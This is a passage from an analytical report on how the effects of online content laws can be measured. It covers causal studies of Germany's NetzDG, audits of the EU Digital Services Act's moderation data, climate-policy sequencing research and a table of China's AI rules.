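The causal studies used the posts themselves instead of the platforms' reports. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2023) compared followers of the AfD in Germany with followers of the Freedom Party, a similar party, in Austria, where NetzDG did not apply. The sample contained 1,337 accounts that could be placed in one group or the other, with a few followers who lived elsewhere counted in the Austrian group. These accounts had posted about 160,000 surviving tweets on migration and religion between July 2016 and June 2019, eighteen months either side of the law's start date.

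Perspective, a Google tool, scored each tweet from 0 to 100 on several kinds of hatefulness, including "identity attack", abuse aimed at someone's group. The average identity-attack score fell from 59.9 to 57.4 in Germany after the law began to apply and rose from 52.8 to 58.6 in the comparison group. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives −8.3 points. But different people tweet at different times, so Andres and Slivko compared each user with the same user's earlier tweets and adjusted for the month, the age of the account, elections and terrorist attacks. Their estimate was −2.6 points, about 5 per cent of the average score and about a third of the simple estimate.

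Andres and Slivko tested the estimate in several ways. When they reran the analysis as if the law had begun a year earlier, they found no effect. German and Austrian trends did not differ systematically before 2018, and leaving out the six months before the law began, when platforms and users might already have been adjusting, did not change the results. They found no clear effect on scores for threats, which the tool detects less reliably.

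NetzDG reduced the number of tweets very likely to be identity attacks by 11 per cent, or about one tweet per user every three months. Someone who watches for abuse online might not notice so small a change. In interviews for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, civil society organisations said that the law had done little to reduce the prevalence or visibility of hate speech. Their impression is consistent with a 5 per cent fall in a score.

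Andres and Slivko think most of the change came from users toning down their language. Hatefulness was already falling in 2018, but Twitter's reported removals did not rise until 2019. Hatefulness scores also fell more clearly for a user's typical tweet than for their worst, whereas deletion should mainly have removed the worst tweets. If they are right, the official reports could not have shown the law's main effect on Twitter, because posts that users never write lead to no complaints or removals.

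Andres and Slivko downloaded the tweets in May 2020, so their data excluded tweets that Twitter had already deleted and all tweets by banned users. They therefore regard their estimate as a lower bound, because the law may have silenced some of the most hateful accounts. This is reasonable for the hate that readers saw, but less certain for what people wrote, because deleting the worst tweets makes the remaining ones less hateful on average even if nobody changes their language. Checking for overblocking would also require the missing tweets.

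The law may also have affected the comparison group. In the first version of their paper, from 2021, Andres and Slivko found spillovers to users outside Germany, which would also make the German effect look smaller than it was. They found no sign that the law drove users off Twitter, since 20 per cent of the German accounts stopped tweeting on these topics after the law, compared with 24 per cent of the others. But someone could stay on Twitter and post the worst abuse on Telegram, which the law did not yet cover.

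### From tweets to attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared users within Germany. They collected every surviving tweet containing the word "refugee" and expected the law to have more effect on users who had posted the most toxic material before it applied. Toxicity is again a Perspective score, roughly the share of readers who would find a tweet offensive. Relative to other users, toxicity fell by 19 per cent among the quarter who had been most toxic and by about 5 per cent among AfD followers.

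The smaller figure, the 5 per cent drop among AfD followers, is the safer estimate. People selected for high scores in one period tend to score lower in the next, because some of them were having an unusually bad spell when they were selected. This affects the AfD followers less, because they were selected for the account they follow rather than for what they tweeted. The 5 per cent drop is also close to the effect that Andres and Slivko found using a different method, though both studies rely on Perspective and on tweets that were still available.

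The researchers used web traffic data to test whether stricter moderation drove people away. They measured how the number of users of covered platforms in Germany changed relative to that of similar uncovered platforms, then subtracted the same difference for other Western countries. This triple difference removes trends that affect all German sites and trends that affect Facebook or Twitter everywhere. By this measure, covered platforms gained 8.1 per cent more unique users. That is consistent with people preferring less hateful platforms, but it does not establish that stricter moderation is profitable.

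The same team then looked at violence, using 10,080 anti-refugee incidents recorded between 2016 and 2020 by the Amadeu Antonio Foundation, a non-profit organisation. If online hate contributes to attacks, a law that reduces it should help most in municipalities where more people were exposed to it, measured here by the number of followers of the AfD's Facebook page relative to population. After the law, incidents fell by 1 per cent more for each standard deviation of exposure, which is the typical gap between a municipality and the average.

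This estimate compares towns with one another, so it misses any effect that was equal everywhere. To estimate the national effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose combined hate crime rate had tracked Germany's before the law. After the law, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes a year per 10,000 people than the mix, or about 250 fewer nationwide.

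Attacks on refugees had peaked in early 2016, well before the law, so some decline was likely anyway. But Jiménez Durán and colleagues show that attacks had followed similar trends in towns with many and few AfD followers before the law was enacted. They found that the effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. They found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees in a long-running household survey. They infer that moderation made attacks harder to organise without changing what people thought.

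Jiménez Durán and colleagues were more cautious about free speech, saying that the law's effect on it is harder to measure and that the policy implications are not obvious. They found no increase in talk about censorship on Twitter, which suggests that most users did not feel silenced, but people who are afraid to speak may not tweet about it either. Refugees and terrorism received less attention after the law. Fewer tweets about refugees could mean less abuse, or that some people had stopped taking part in a lawful argument. Two of the researchers sounded more certain a year later, when Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, credited NetzDG with "instant online and offline effects".

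### Whether the evidence came in time

Lawmakers did not wait for the evaluation. The justice ministry's draft amendment, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (BMJV, 2020), dates from January 2020, the month Eifert's opinion was due. The government's bill of the same title (Bundesregierung, 2020) reached parliament in April, more than four months before the cabinet adopted the evaluation report. By the end of that year the European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that would replace most of NetzDG.

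| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Maas presents the first draft of NetzDG |
| 1 January 2018 | Deadlines and fines apply |
| July 2018 | Platforms publish their first reports |
| January 2020 | Justice ministry drafts an amendment |
| April 2020 | Government sends the amendment to parliament |
| September 2020 | Cabinet adopts the evaluation report |
| December 2020 | European Commission proposes the DSA |
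| June 2021 | Amended NetzDG takes effect |
| December 2021 | First version of Andres and Slivko's study |
| September 2022 | Early version of the study by Jiménez Durán and colleagues |
| October 2022 | EU adopts the DSA |
| March 2023 | Andres and Slivko revise their study |
| February 2024 | DSA applies in full; Jiménez Durán and colleagues publish the version described above |

The evaluation was still of some use for the amendment, because its findings on procedure did not require a causal estimate. Eifert found that some platforms had made complaining too difficult and that users had too few ways to challenge decisions. The amendment required complaint forms close to the post and a procedure for contesting removals, and it gave the Federal Office of Justice wider supervisory powers. It also required platforms to report which stage of their review had led to a removal, which filled one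 of the gaps in the earlier reports. But the DSA displaced the German rules in 2024, less than three years after the amendment took effect.

The studies of the law's effects came too late to inform the amendment. The first version of Andres and Slivko's study appeared ten months before the EU adopted the DSA, but a year after the Commission had settled on its proposal. The early version of the second study appeared after negotiators had reached a political agreement on the DSA. Other countries had meanwhile copied NetzDG before anyone had estimated its effects. Austria, the comparison country, introduced its own platform law in 2021, and Germany added a duty to report criminal posts to the federal police in February 2022. A study of later years would have had fewer neighbouring countries without such a law to compare with Germany, and more overlapping rules to account for.

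Publishing the two studies earlier might not have settled much in the EU's negotiations over the DSA. NetzDG's deadlines, complaint forms, fines and reports began together, and both studies estimate only their combined effect. The negotiators were choosing among these measures, and the DSA as adopted has no fixed 24-hour deadline.

### Which effects could be measured

Much of the delay was avoidable. Andres and Slivko downloaded the tweets for their study in May 2020, four months before the cabinet adopted an evaluation that contained no comparable estimate. The posts were public, the scoring tool already existed, and Austria was an obvious comparison. If the government had commissioned such a study when the law passed, it could have had a first result in time for the amendment. Basic monitoring also lapsed. The contract of the body that checked the complaint procedures was not renewed after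 2020, and by April 2021 the Federal Office of Justice had not found a successor.

Independent academics could measure only what they had data on, and this is the main sense in which NetzDG was "poorly measurable". They estimated the change in tweets about refugees fairly well, using two different comparisons. Their estimate of the effect on violence is less certain because it depends on more assumptions about what would have happened without the law as the refugee crisis faded. Neither study examined the content of posts on Facebook or YouTube, although the law covered both.

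No one measured the law's effect on lawful speech, which can't be determined from the tweets still online. An evaluator would have had to judge a random sample of removed posts against German law. With 1,000 posts, the evaluator could have estimated a 10 per cent error rate to within about two percentage points. NetzDG required platforms to keep removed content for a limited time, so the material existed, but the platforms held it. The evaluator would also have had to compare these removals with those made under the platforms' own guidelines before 2018, to separate errors caused by the law from those the platforms were already making.

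## What the Digital Services Act's data can and cannot show

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gave researchers far more data than NetzDG had. NetzDG reports covered only posts that someone had complained about. Under the DSA, platforms must file a public record of nearly every moderation decision, including those made without a complaint. Since 2025, their periodic reports have also had to follow a common template.

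The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since 17 February 2024. It mostly regulates procedure, because national law still decides most of what is illegal. Platforms must let anyone report content they believe is illegal, and must prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations approved by national authorities. They must also explain their decisions to the users affected and let them appeal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or threats to fundamental rights, and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

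### The database and the reports

Whenever a platform removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement gives the decision, the facts behind it, the law or platform rule that the user broke, whether software played a part and how to appeal (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*). The platform files the same information in the Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The entry contains no link to the post, and the platform does not have to record the post's language. Platforms need not file anything when they remove content because a court or public authority ordered it.

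The second source is the transparency report, in which a platform gives totals for a reporting period. It covers decisions, notices from users, appeals, the accuracy of automated systems and the number of moderators. Early reports differed so much in format that researchers could not compare them systematically, so the Commission required platforms to use standard templates from 1 July 2025.

Both sources describe what platforms did, but they do not give the share of posts that are illegal or the share of removed posts that were lawful, which an evaluator of the Act would most want to know. The data could still help if they reliably recorded how moderation changed, and two audits have tested whether they do.

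### A test during the 2024 European elections

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for a change in moderation around the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024, when they had good reason to expect one. They collected 1.58 billion statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU filed between 1 March and 31 October 2024. They compared the periods before the vote, between the vote and the election of the Commission's president on 18 July, and afterwards. For each platform, they measured the trend in the number of decisions per day and in the delay between a post's publication and the decision on it.

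On most platforms the number of decisions grew only slightly faster in the middle phase. The researchers then checked whether platforms had dealt with election posts late, which would have produced many decisions from September onwards about posts from June and July. They found no such pattern.

The researchers also examined the eight most prominent one-day peaks and could link only one to the elections. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against a burst of comments, already several weeks old, that it classed as election misinformation. The researchers could make the link because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category, "negative effects on civic discourse or elections". TikTok's peak on 10 May consisted of mass account suspensions, which TikTok explained so generically that the researchers could not tell whether they were related to the elections.

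Tessa and colleagues tentatively attribute other shifts to news events. Five platforms' figures changed on 29 June, when the EU adopted sanctions against Belarus, and three changed on 19 July, when a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled Windows computers around the world. These explanations are weak because something newsworthy happens on most days and the records don't show what the posts were about.

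The overall result may mean that platforms changed little, although their own risk assessments described extra monitoring, dedicated teams and new automated tools for the elections. It may also mean that they acted in ways the database did not capture. Measures that stop a post from spreading before anyone has to moderate it produce no statement of reasons. Many of the statements platforms do file are also vague. On average, 41 per cent gave the reason as "scope of platform service", a catch-all that covers matters from age limits to nudity, down only slightly from 43 per cent in the database's first 100 days. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in any of the optional fields. Tessa and colleagues add that there may have been little election content to moderate.

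Platforms' responses to an election are easier to detect in the database than their responses to the DSA, because the election had a fixed date, the researchers had three months of records from before it, and most of the platforms said they had responded. If the database cannot distinguish a platform that did nothing about the election from one whose response went unrecorded, it cannot show which happened after a law that came into force before the records began.

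### Where a platform's two accounts disagree

The templates made a second kind of check possible. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' first harmonised reports, for the second half of 2025, with the 630 million statements the platforms filed in those months. The two sources should roughly agree. The table covers decisions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules and decisions that followed a user's notice of illegal content. YouTube's own-initiative figures leave out advertisements, which it reports separately.

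| Platform | Own initiative: database | Own initiative: report | After a notice: database | After a notice: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87m | 171.81m | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| Instagram | 53.09m | 55.92m | 81,599 | 89,275 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15m | 4.01m | 24,570 | 484 |
| Pinterest | 168.57m | 184.34m | 335 | 1,362 |
| Snapchat | 0.69m | 19.79m | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| TikTok | 169.18m | 258.69m | 59,412 | 95,993 |
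| X | none | 20.87m | none | 388,095 |
| YouTube | 0.17m | 29.95m | 210,933 | 418,761 |

For own-initiative decisions, the report and database counts for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest match to within about 10 per cent. YouTube's report contains more than 170 times as many as the database. Snapchat's report lists almost 20 million, but it filed only 2.45 million statements of any kind in the database, so filing decisions in the wrong category cannot explain most of the gap. It might explain some of it, because Snapchat's count of notice-driven decisions is much larger in the database than in its report.

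X filed about 220,000 statements, nearly all of them about synthetic media such as deepfakes. According to these statements, people reviewed practically every post on the day it appeared, without automated help. Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible. X's transparency report was much more detailed and consistent than the statements, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the report and the statements.

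The filing dates are also unreliable. Platforms must file "without undue delay", but X filed nothing on 52 days of the half-year, and its median delay was 31 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was almost 18 days. Counts of statements by filing date therefore show gaps and spikes that never occurred in moderation.

Some of the figures are hard to interpret. YouTube reported that the recall of its automated moderation (the share of rule-breaking content it catches) was 0.0015 for users' posts and 0.9996 for advertisements. It also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants, so a rate of removals per Dutch user would mean little.

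Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is closer to the truth. Some of the contradictions may come from errors, others from different readings of the same instruction. Either would mislead an evaluator tracking the figures over time. If YouTube began submitting to the database every decision counted in its report, its own-initiative count there would rise more than a hundredfold without any change in what it removes. The Commission also adjusted the database's categories in 2025 to fit the new templates, so a change in the figures around that date may come from the new categories.

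The Digital Services Act's data also separates decisions based on the law from those based on platforms' own terms, as NetzDG's reports did. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 per cent of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. When a post breaks both the law and their own rules, LinkedIn and Pinterest record it under their rules. The records therefore can't show how much illegal content the platforms removed, just as YouTube's German reports could not.

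### No untreated group and no baseline

The larger problem is estimating what would have happened without the Act, and better records would not solve it. Andres and Slivko could compare Germany with Austria because NetzDG applied only in Germany, but the DSA applies in all 27 EU member states, and its main duties began on the same dates in each.

Comparing countries where the Act changed much with countries where it changed little could reveal its effects only if platforms make different decisions in different countries. Germany and Austria, for example, already had platform laws, while many other members did not. But Papaevangelou and Votta found that, in 439 million statements from the database's first four months, platforms applied 99.13 per cent of decisions across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. Only TikTok, YouTube and X showed much difference between countries.

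Countries outside the EU are not a clean comparison group either. *EU Digital Services Act Lacks Transparency to Assess Its Impact* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that platforms adopt European standards elsewhere to simplify compliance. If they do, comparing the EU with those countries would understate the Act's effect. ITIF also finds the public records too limited to assess how this practice affects free speech.

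Some of those countries have also passed laws of their own, such as the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) shows how this overlap can complicate measurement. The study used a synthetic control, the method that Jiménez Durán and colleagues applied to hate crime, to examine one website after the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Posting rose significantly, and the increase held up when the researchers changed the assumed start date. But the rise appeared to begin before the American law, and they could not tell whether users were anticipating that law or responding to a British enforcement deadline.

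Within the EU, the clearest dividing line between platforms is size. The heaviest duties begin four months after the Commission designates a platform as having 45 million users or more. An evaluator could compare platforms just above this threshold with platforms just below it, before and after designation. LinkedIn, for example, had 45.2 million users when it became subject to these duties in 2023. But few platforms are near the threshold, they differ in much besides size, and each counts its own users. Even a successful comparison would measure only the effect of the extra duties, because the other duties apply to platforms on both sides of the threshold.

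There is also no common baseline. The database opened eleven months after the EU adopted the Act and a month after the largest platforms had to comply, so its first statements come from companies that had had time to adapt. Before then, nobody had measured the share of illegal posts in every member state using one definition. The tests under the EU's voluntary code on hate speech had covered only removal rates.

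NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, tried to measure the Act's effect by using AI models to compare Facebook posts by Polish and Lithuanian accounts before and after the Act came into force. The models identified 959 harmful posts from 2023 and 1,392 from 2024. Those counts depend on how many posts the researchers examined, so the share of posts that were harmful is the relevant measure, and the researchers could not claim an overall improvement in that share. Without a comparison group, this result does not show whether the Act had any effect.

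*A Positive Sign That the DSA Is Working?* is more hopeful. Its publisher's monitoring tool collected 90 million messages between September 2023 and May 2024, and toxicity began to fall in February 2024, the month the Act took full effect. The timing suggests the Act may have helped, but the largest platforms had already been under it for six months. Toxicity had also risen during most of 2023, and a rise is often followed by a fall without any new law.

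HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people who face abuse online, tested compliance instead. Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported illegal posts to major platforms and challenged many refusals through internal complaints and outside dispute bodies. Platforms removed only about half of the posts. The result is useful evidence that the Act's procedures often fail the people who use them, but HateAid chose which posts to report, and no matching test exists from before the Act. No published study appears to have estimated the Act's effect on illegal or harmful content with a comparison group.

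### Fifty million reversed decisions

The most prominent official evidence for the Act comes from appeals. In February 2026, the European Commission announced that users had appealed against 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal procedures since the Act began to apply. Platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed.

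Platforms reversed their own decisions after review in nearly 50 million cases, which is evidence of mistakes. The German government had no such figure when it concluded that NetzDG had not led to overblocking. The 50 million figure understates the errors because many people never appeal when platforms remove their lawful posts.

The figures are much weaker evidence of what the Act achieved. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because users could already appeal in some places. Germany, for example, had required platforms to offer a way to contest removals since 2021. The Commission's announcement contains no figure for appeals before the Act, so the number the Act added is unknown.

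The number of reversals can also rise when moderation gets worse. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts in a year, 50 of them by mistake, and reverses 20 of those mistakes on appeal. The next year, to avoid fines, it removes 1,200 posts, 150 of them by mistake, and reverses 60. Successful appeals have tripled, but so has the number of lawful posts that stay down, from 30 to 90. To judge whether the Act protects lawful speech, an evaluator would need to compare the number of uncorrected wrongful removals with and without the Act.

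The 30 per cent also does not apply to moderation as a whole. The eight platforms in the two audits filed 1.58 billion statements in eight months of 2024 and 630 million in the second half of 2025, so users probably appealed fewer than a tenth of all decisions. People are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong. The dispute bodies' cases are an even smaller and less typical selection, because they come from users determined enough to take a dispute outside the platform.

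Appeals over removed posts provide no information about illegal posts that stayed online. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* has a similar limit. It describes how platforms changed their systems and interfaces, and states that it does not prejudge any later assessment. Such changes are a necessary step towards reducing harm, but they are evidence of compliance rather than of reduced harm.

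### What evaluators could know by November 2027

Article 91 of the Act sets the timetable for official reviews. The first report was due on 17 November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) explains that this report only had to cover how the 45-million threshold works and how the Act interacts with other EU laws. The Commission's staff drew on a contractor's study and on surveys of 56 authorities, 21 online services and 20 civil society organisations, on topics such as overlapping rules and users' awareness of their rights. The European Commission's *Report on application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (DSA)* (2025) concluded that the Act and other EU laws mostly reinforce one another, but acknowledged that the legal landscape was becoming more complex. The report's scope did not include whether the Act had reduced illegal content.

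The full evaluation is due in November 2027, five years after the Act entered into force. The evaluators will have to separate its effects from those of several newer laws. The EU adopted a regulation on political advertising in March 2024, the European Media Freedom Act in April and the AI Act in June, all within four months of the DSA applying in full. The Commission has also said it may use a wider "Digital Fitness Check" to find improvements to its digital rules. That could lead lawmakers to amend the DSA before the evaluation is finished, as happened with NetzDG.

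Defenders of the Act can reply that it is still new and that ways of measuring it are improving. Up to four half-yearly rounds of harmonised reports could be available by November 2027. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define terms such as "automated" more precisely and to use software to check every report before publication, which would remove many of the errors they found. Tessa and colleagues expect more from Article 40, which entitles vetted researchers to data that platforms do not publish. Researchers could use these data to check a statement of reasons against the platform's own records.

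Access to the removed posts would fill the most serious gap in the NetzDG studies, because lawyers could judge how many posts in a random sample were lawful. The Digital Services Act seems to allow such a study, because Article 40 covers research on systemic risks, which include threats to fundamental rights. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) identifies two obstacles. The meaning of "systemic risk" is still uncertain, so platforms and regulators can disagree about whether a project qualifies. Researchers must also specify the data they want without knowing what a platform collects.

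Even full access to platforms' data would not make up for the missing comparison group, and it would help with the baseline only if platforms had kept suitable records from before 2023. The new data are better suited to measuring the effects of a later rule than those of the Act itself. If the Commission keeps its categories stable and platforms file completely, an evaluator in 2030 could compare moderation before and after a rule that the EU adds in 2028. The evaluator would still need a separate measure of how much illegal content users see. Researchers could obtain one by sampling posts in each country now, before lawmakers propose the rule.

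## How an early rule changes what can be passed later

An early rule changes what legislators can pass next, because it creates new industries, lobbies and expert agencies. Most research on policy sequencing studies this effect, mainly in climate policy. Researchers ask which first step makes stricter later steps possible. Lawmakers who want to measure one rule before adding another instead want to know what the first rule achieved.

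Many economists regard a carbon price, either a tax on emissions or a market in a limited number of emission permits, as the cheapest way to cut greenhouse gases. Yet by the end of 2020 only about 40 countries had one at national level. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2018), in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency*, propose that governments overcome the barriers to stricter policy one at a time. At any moment, the most restrictive barrier determines how strict a policy can be. A government starts with a measure that this barrier allows. If that measure lowers the barrier, the government can tighten its policy until it meets the next one.

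An earlier and longer version of the work, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), describes four barriers and the early measures that may lower each.

| Barrier | Early measure | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Clean technology costs too much | Subsidise it until it becomes cheaper | Higher targets at a bearable price |
| Opponents are organised and supporters are not | Pay or exempt the opponents; create firms that profit from the policy | A coalition for stricter rules |
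| Agencies lack expertise, or another body can block the policy | Start with familiar tools and existing agencies | Rules that need more skill or wider consent |
| Other countries do nothing and gain from it | Form alliances; spread cheap technology | Strict rules that don't drive industry abroad |

Germany's support for renewable electricity illustrates all four. The environment ministry, founded in 1986 to deal with nuclear safety, knew little about energy policy. It gained experience by running a modest support law from 1991, and used that experience to design the Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, which guaranteed producers a grid connection and a fixed price for years ahead. Solar power then needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour. Costs fell steeply as the market grew, and the subsidies created manufacturers and investors with a stake in the policy, which helped to overcome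 the large utilities' resistance. Germany also pressed for common climate targets in the EU. It raised its own 2020 target for renewables from 20 to 30 per cent of electricity, and later added a target of at least 80 per cent by 2050.

Germany's early renewables law set no limit on new installations, and the surcharge on electricity bills rose from €35.90 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.70 in 2013. The government responded by replacing the fixed price with a premium on top of the market price, and later set the premium by auction. By 2016 it had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's power, from some or all of the surcharge. Pahle and colleagues call the worst outcome a "bad lock-in", in which the early measure blocks the later one. They cite anecdotal evidence that the renewables industry opposes a stricter carbon price because the price would replace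 its subsidies.

### Evidence from large emitters, the EU and Swiss voters

Pahle and colleagues say that to prove a sequence worked, an analyst must show that a barrier existed, explain how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result. They concede that this is very hard. Solar power, for example, became cheaper largely because of the world market, so Germany might have been able to raise its targets even if its own subsidy programme had been smaller.

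*Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) examines the order in which the G20 economies and other large emitters adopted climate policies. Fifteen of these countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. The researchers sorted climate policies into eight types, such as regulation, subsidies and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15 countries, compared with about two if the order were random.

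The order alone does not show that the earlier policies helped. Governments may leave carbon pricing until last simply because it is the least popular measure. Linsenmeier and colleagues therefore also counted how many of 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries adopting a carbon price had used about 11 more than randomly matched countries without one. The link weakened when the researchers allowed for differences such as income and education. The same correlation would appear if governments planning a carbon price adopted other measures to prepare for it. Five of the 15 countries joined a single EU scheme, so the sample contains fewer than 15 independent decisions. The researchers do not regard the relationship as necessarily causal.

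Case studies are more informative about the mechanism. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, used documents and 19 interviews, mostly with officials, to trace the history of the EU's emissions trading system and its renewable energy directive. When trading began with a pilot phase in 2005, governments had no reliable data on individual firms' emissions and little experience of running a permit registry. They gained both during the pilot. Each member state set its own cap and gave nearly all its permits away. Together they issued too many, so the price stayed low. The low price made industry's warnings about ruinous costs less credible and gave reformers a reason to tighten the system. Member states had also grown tired of haggling with their own industries, and in 2008 they accepted a single EU cap. That cap fell by 1.74 per cent a year from 2013, and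 a later reform raised the rate to 2.2 per cent.

The EU's renewables directive gave each member state a binding target in 2009. The EU dropped these national targets in 2018, although it raised the overall target from 20 to 32 per cent. Between those years, badly designed subsidies became very expensive in Spain, Italy, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic, and governments cut them sharply. Seven interviewees blamed this experience for governments' reluctance to accept stricter EU rules.

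In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue that early support for clean technology builds interest groups that back later cuts in emissions, though they also warn of excess profits and lock-in. The study by Leipprand and colleagues only partly supports this idea of a winning coalition. In the EU, the renewables lobby initially opposed emissions trading as a threat to its subsidies, and the two camps were rivals for years before moving closer. Leipprand and colleagues credit falling technology costs and learning among officials more than any alliance. Many of their interviewees were German, and they chose two policies in which they expected to find sequencing, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

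Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy*, asked whether early benefits make voters more willing to accept later costs. They surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a referendum in which 51.6 per cent rejected a stricter carbon law. Respondents rated hypothetical policy packages with randomly varied tax levels on a scale from 1 to 5. Among voters who said that existing rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had not influenced them, average support fell from 3.04 for packages without a petrol tax to 2.66 for those with the highest petrol tax. Among voters who said the rewards had influenced them, it fell only from 3.16 to 3.09.

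The experiment randomised the taxes but could not randomise people's experience of earlier policies, so Montfort and colleagues call their main results correlative. They argue that political outlook is unlikely to explain the results, because the correlation was strongest among right-wing voters. But a right-wing voter who says climate subsidies changed his behaviour may already have been unusually sympathetic to climate policy.

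The result for electric car chargers is weaker than it looks, because voters in places with no chargers and places with many supported the highest petrol tax about equally. They differed mainly in how they rated packages with no petrol tax. Support fell from 3.16 without the tax to 2.86 with the highest tax where there were no chargers, and from 2.94 to 2.89 where there were many. In 2023, Swiss voters approved a climate law based on subsidies with 59.1 per cent of the vote, which confirms that benefits are popular but doesn't show whether they make taxes acceptable later.

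### When winning support conflicts with measuring

A government that wants to build support adds the next rule as soon as it has the votes, because the opportunity may pass, whereas measuring the first rule's effect requires a gap long enough for that effect to settle. Some climate sequences took well over a decade, but governments filled the time with other measures. By the time the 15 countries studied by Linsenmeier and colleagues adopted carbon pricing, they had used an average of 29.5 of the 48 combinations. This policy accumulation makes the effect of the carbon price hard to isolate.

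The EU's renewable energy subsidies and its emissions cap show how rules can interfere with each other. Subsidised wind and solar plants reduce the power sector's need for emission permits, which lowers the permit price and lets other firms emit more under the same cap. Opponents of the subsidies made this argument, but Leipprand and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of how large the effect was.

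The conflict is sharpest when the early rule works by creating beneficiaries, because they will defend it whatever an evaluation shows. Germany's renewables firms defended their subsidies when these were an obstacle to a stricter carbon price. Politicians who rely on voters believing that the first measure worked also have little reason to fund a study that might show otherwise.

The two aims are compatible when the first step builds data and expertise. The pilot phase of the EU's emissions trading system probably did little for the climate, but it gave officials the emissions figures for individual firms that they needed to set a sensible cap and judge its effect. Officials can also take a baseline before the first rule applies, such as current emissions or the share of harmful posts on a platform, without delaying the second rule.

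### Early laws that stick and spread

A law can create groups with an interest in keeping it. Pahle and colleagues hope to use this process in climate policy, while Dickinson and Frazier fear it. Such groups can protect a beneficial law, as when utilities and renewable energy companies helped to defeat a 2010 ballot initiative that would in effect have repealed California's limits on greenhouse gases. But the same kind of coalition can also prevent the repeal of a rule that turns out to be harmful.

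The California furniture rule that Dickinson and Frazier blame for spreading flame retardants through American homes shows how hard an early rule can be to replace. From 1975 the state required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame, and manufacturers added the chemicals to pass the test. Officials could change this agency standard without a new statute, but makers of flame retardants lobbied to keep it. The state did not replace it until 2013, when it adopted a test that manufacturers could pass without the chemicals.

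Other early rules lasted much less time. Spain and several other countries cut their renewable subsidies within a few years, even for plants already built, and Germany redesigned its subsidies after 14 years. The EU abandoned its binding national targets after nine years. In these cases, the costs soon became visible to governments or electricity customers. By contrast, the harm from flame retardants was spread over millions of households, few of which knew about it, while the sales went to a handful of companies. Early rules seem most likely to last when a few organised groups benefit and the costs are thinly spread or hidden.

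If so, measurement can partly help by revealing costs that nobody would otherwise notice. The legal form of a rule matters too. Pahle and colleagues point out that an agency can undo its own regulation, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature. California's agencies introduced several climate measures as regulations before the legislature wrote them into law. Lawmakers who want to learn from a rule could follow the same order and wait for the results before making it a statute.

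The spread of a rule to other jurisdictions is harder to judge, because good rules spread in the same ways as bad ones. Under the federal Clean Air Act, California can seek permission to set stricter vehicle emission standards than the national ones, and other states may adopt them. Repeated rounds of this led to stricter federal standards. In 2021 the federal government also made California's revised furniture test a national standard, so the correction spread as the mistake had. Whether a rule is good or bad, evaluators lose a comparison group when other jurisdictions adopt it.

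### China's four AI rules

China has regulated AI through a series of narrow rules, an approach that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls incremental and sector-specific. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the start dates and main duties of the four rules below. "Deep synthesis" is Chinese regulators' term for media that software has generated or altered, including deepfakes.

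| Rule | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | File influential algorithms with the regulator |
| Deep synthesis | 10 January 2023 | Label synthetic media; obtain consent before imitating a person |
| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before public release; use lawful training data; keep to "core socialist values" |
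| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden markers in a file's metadata |

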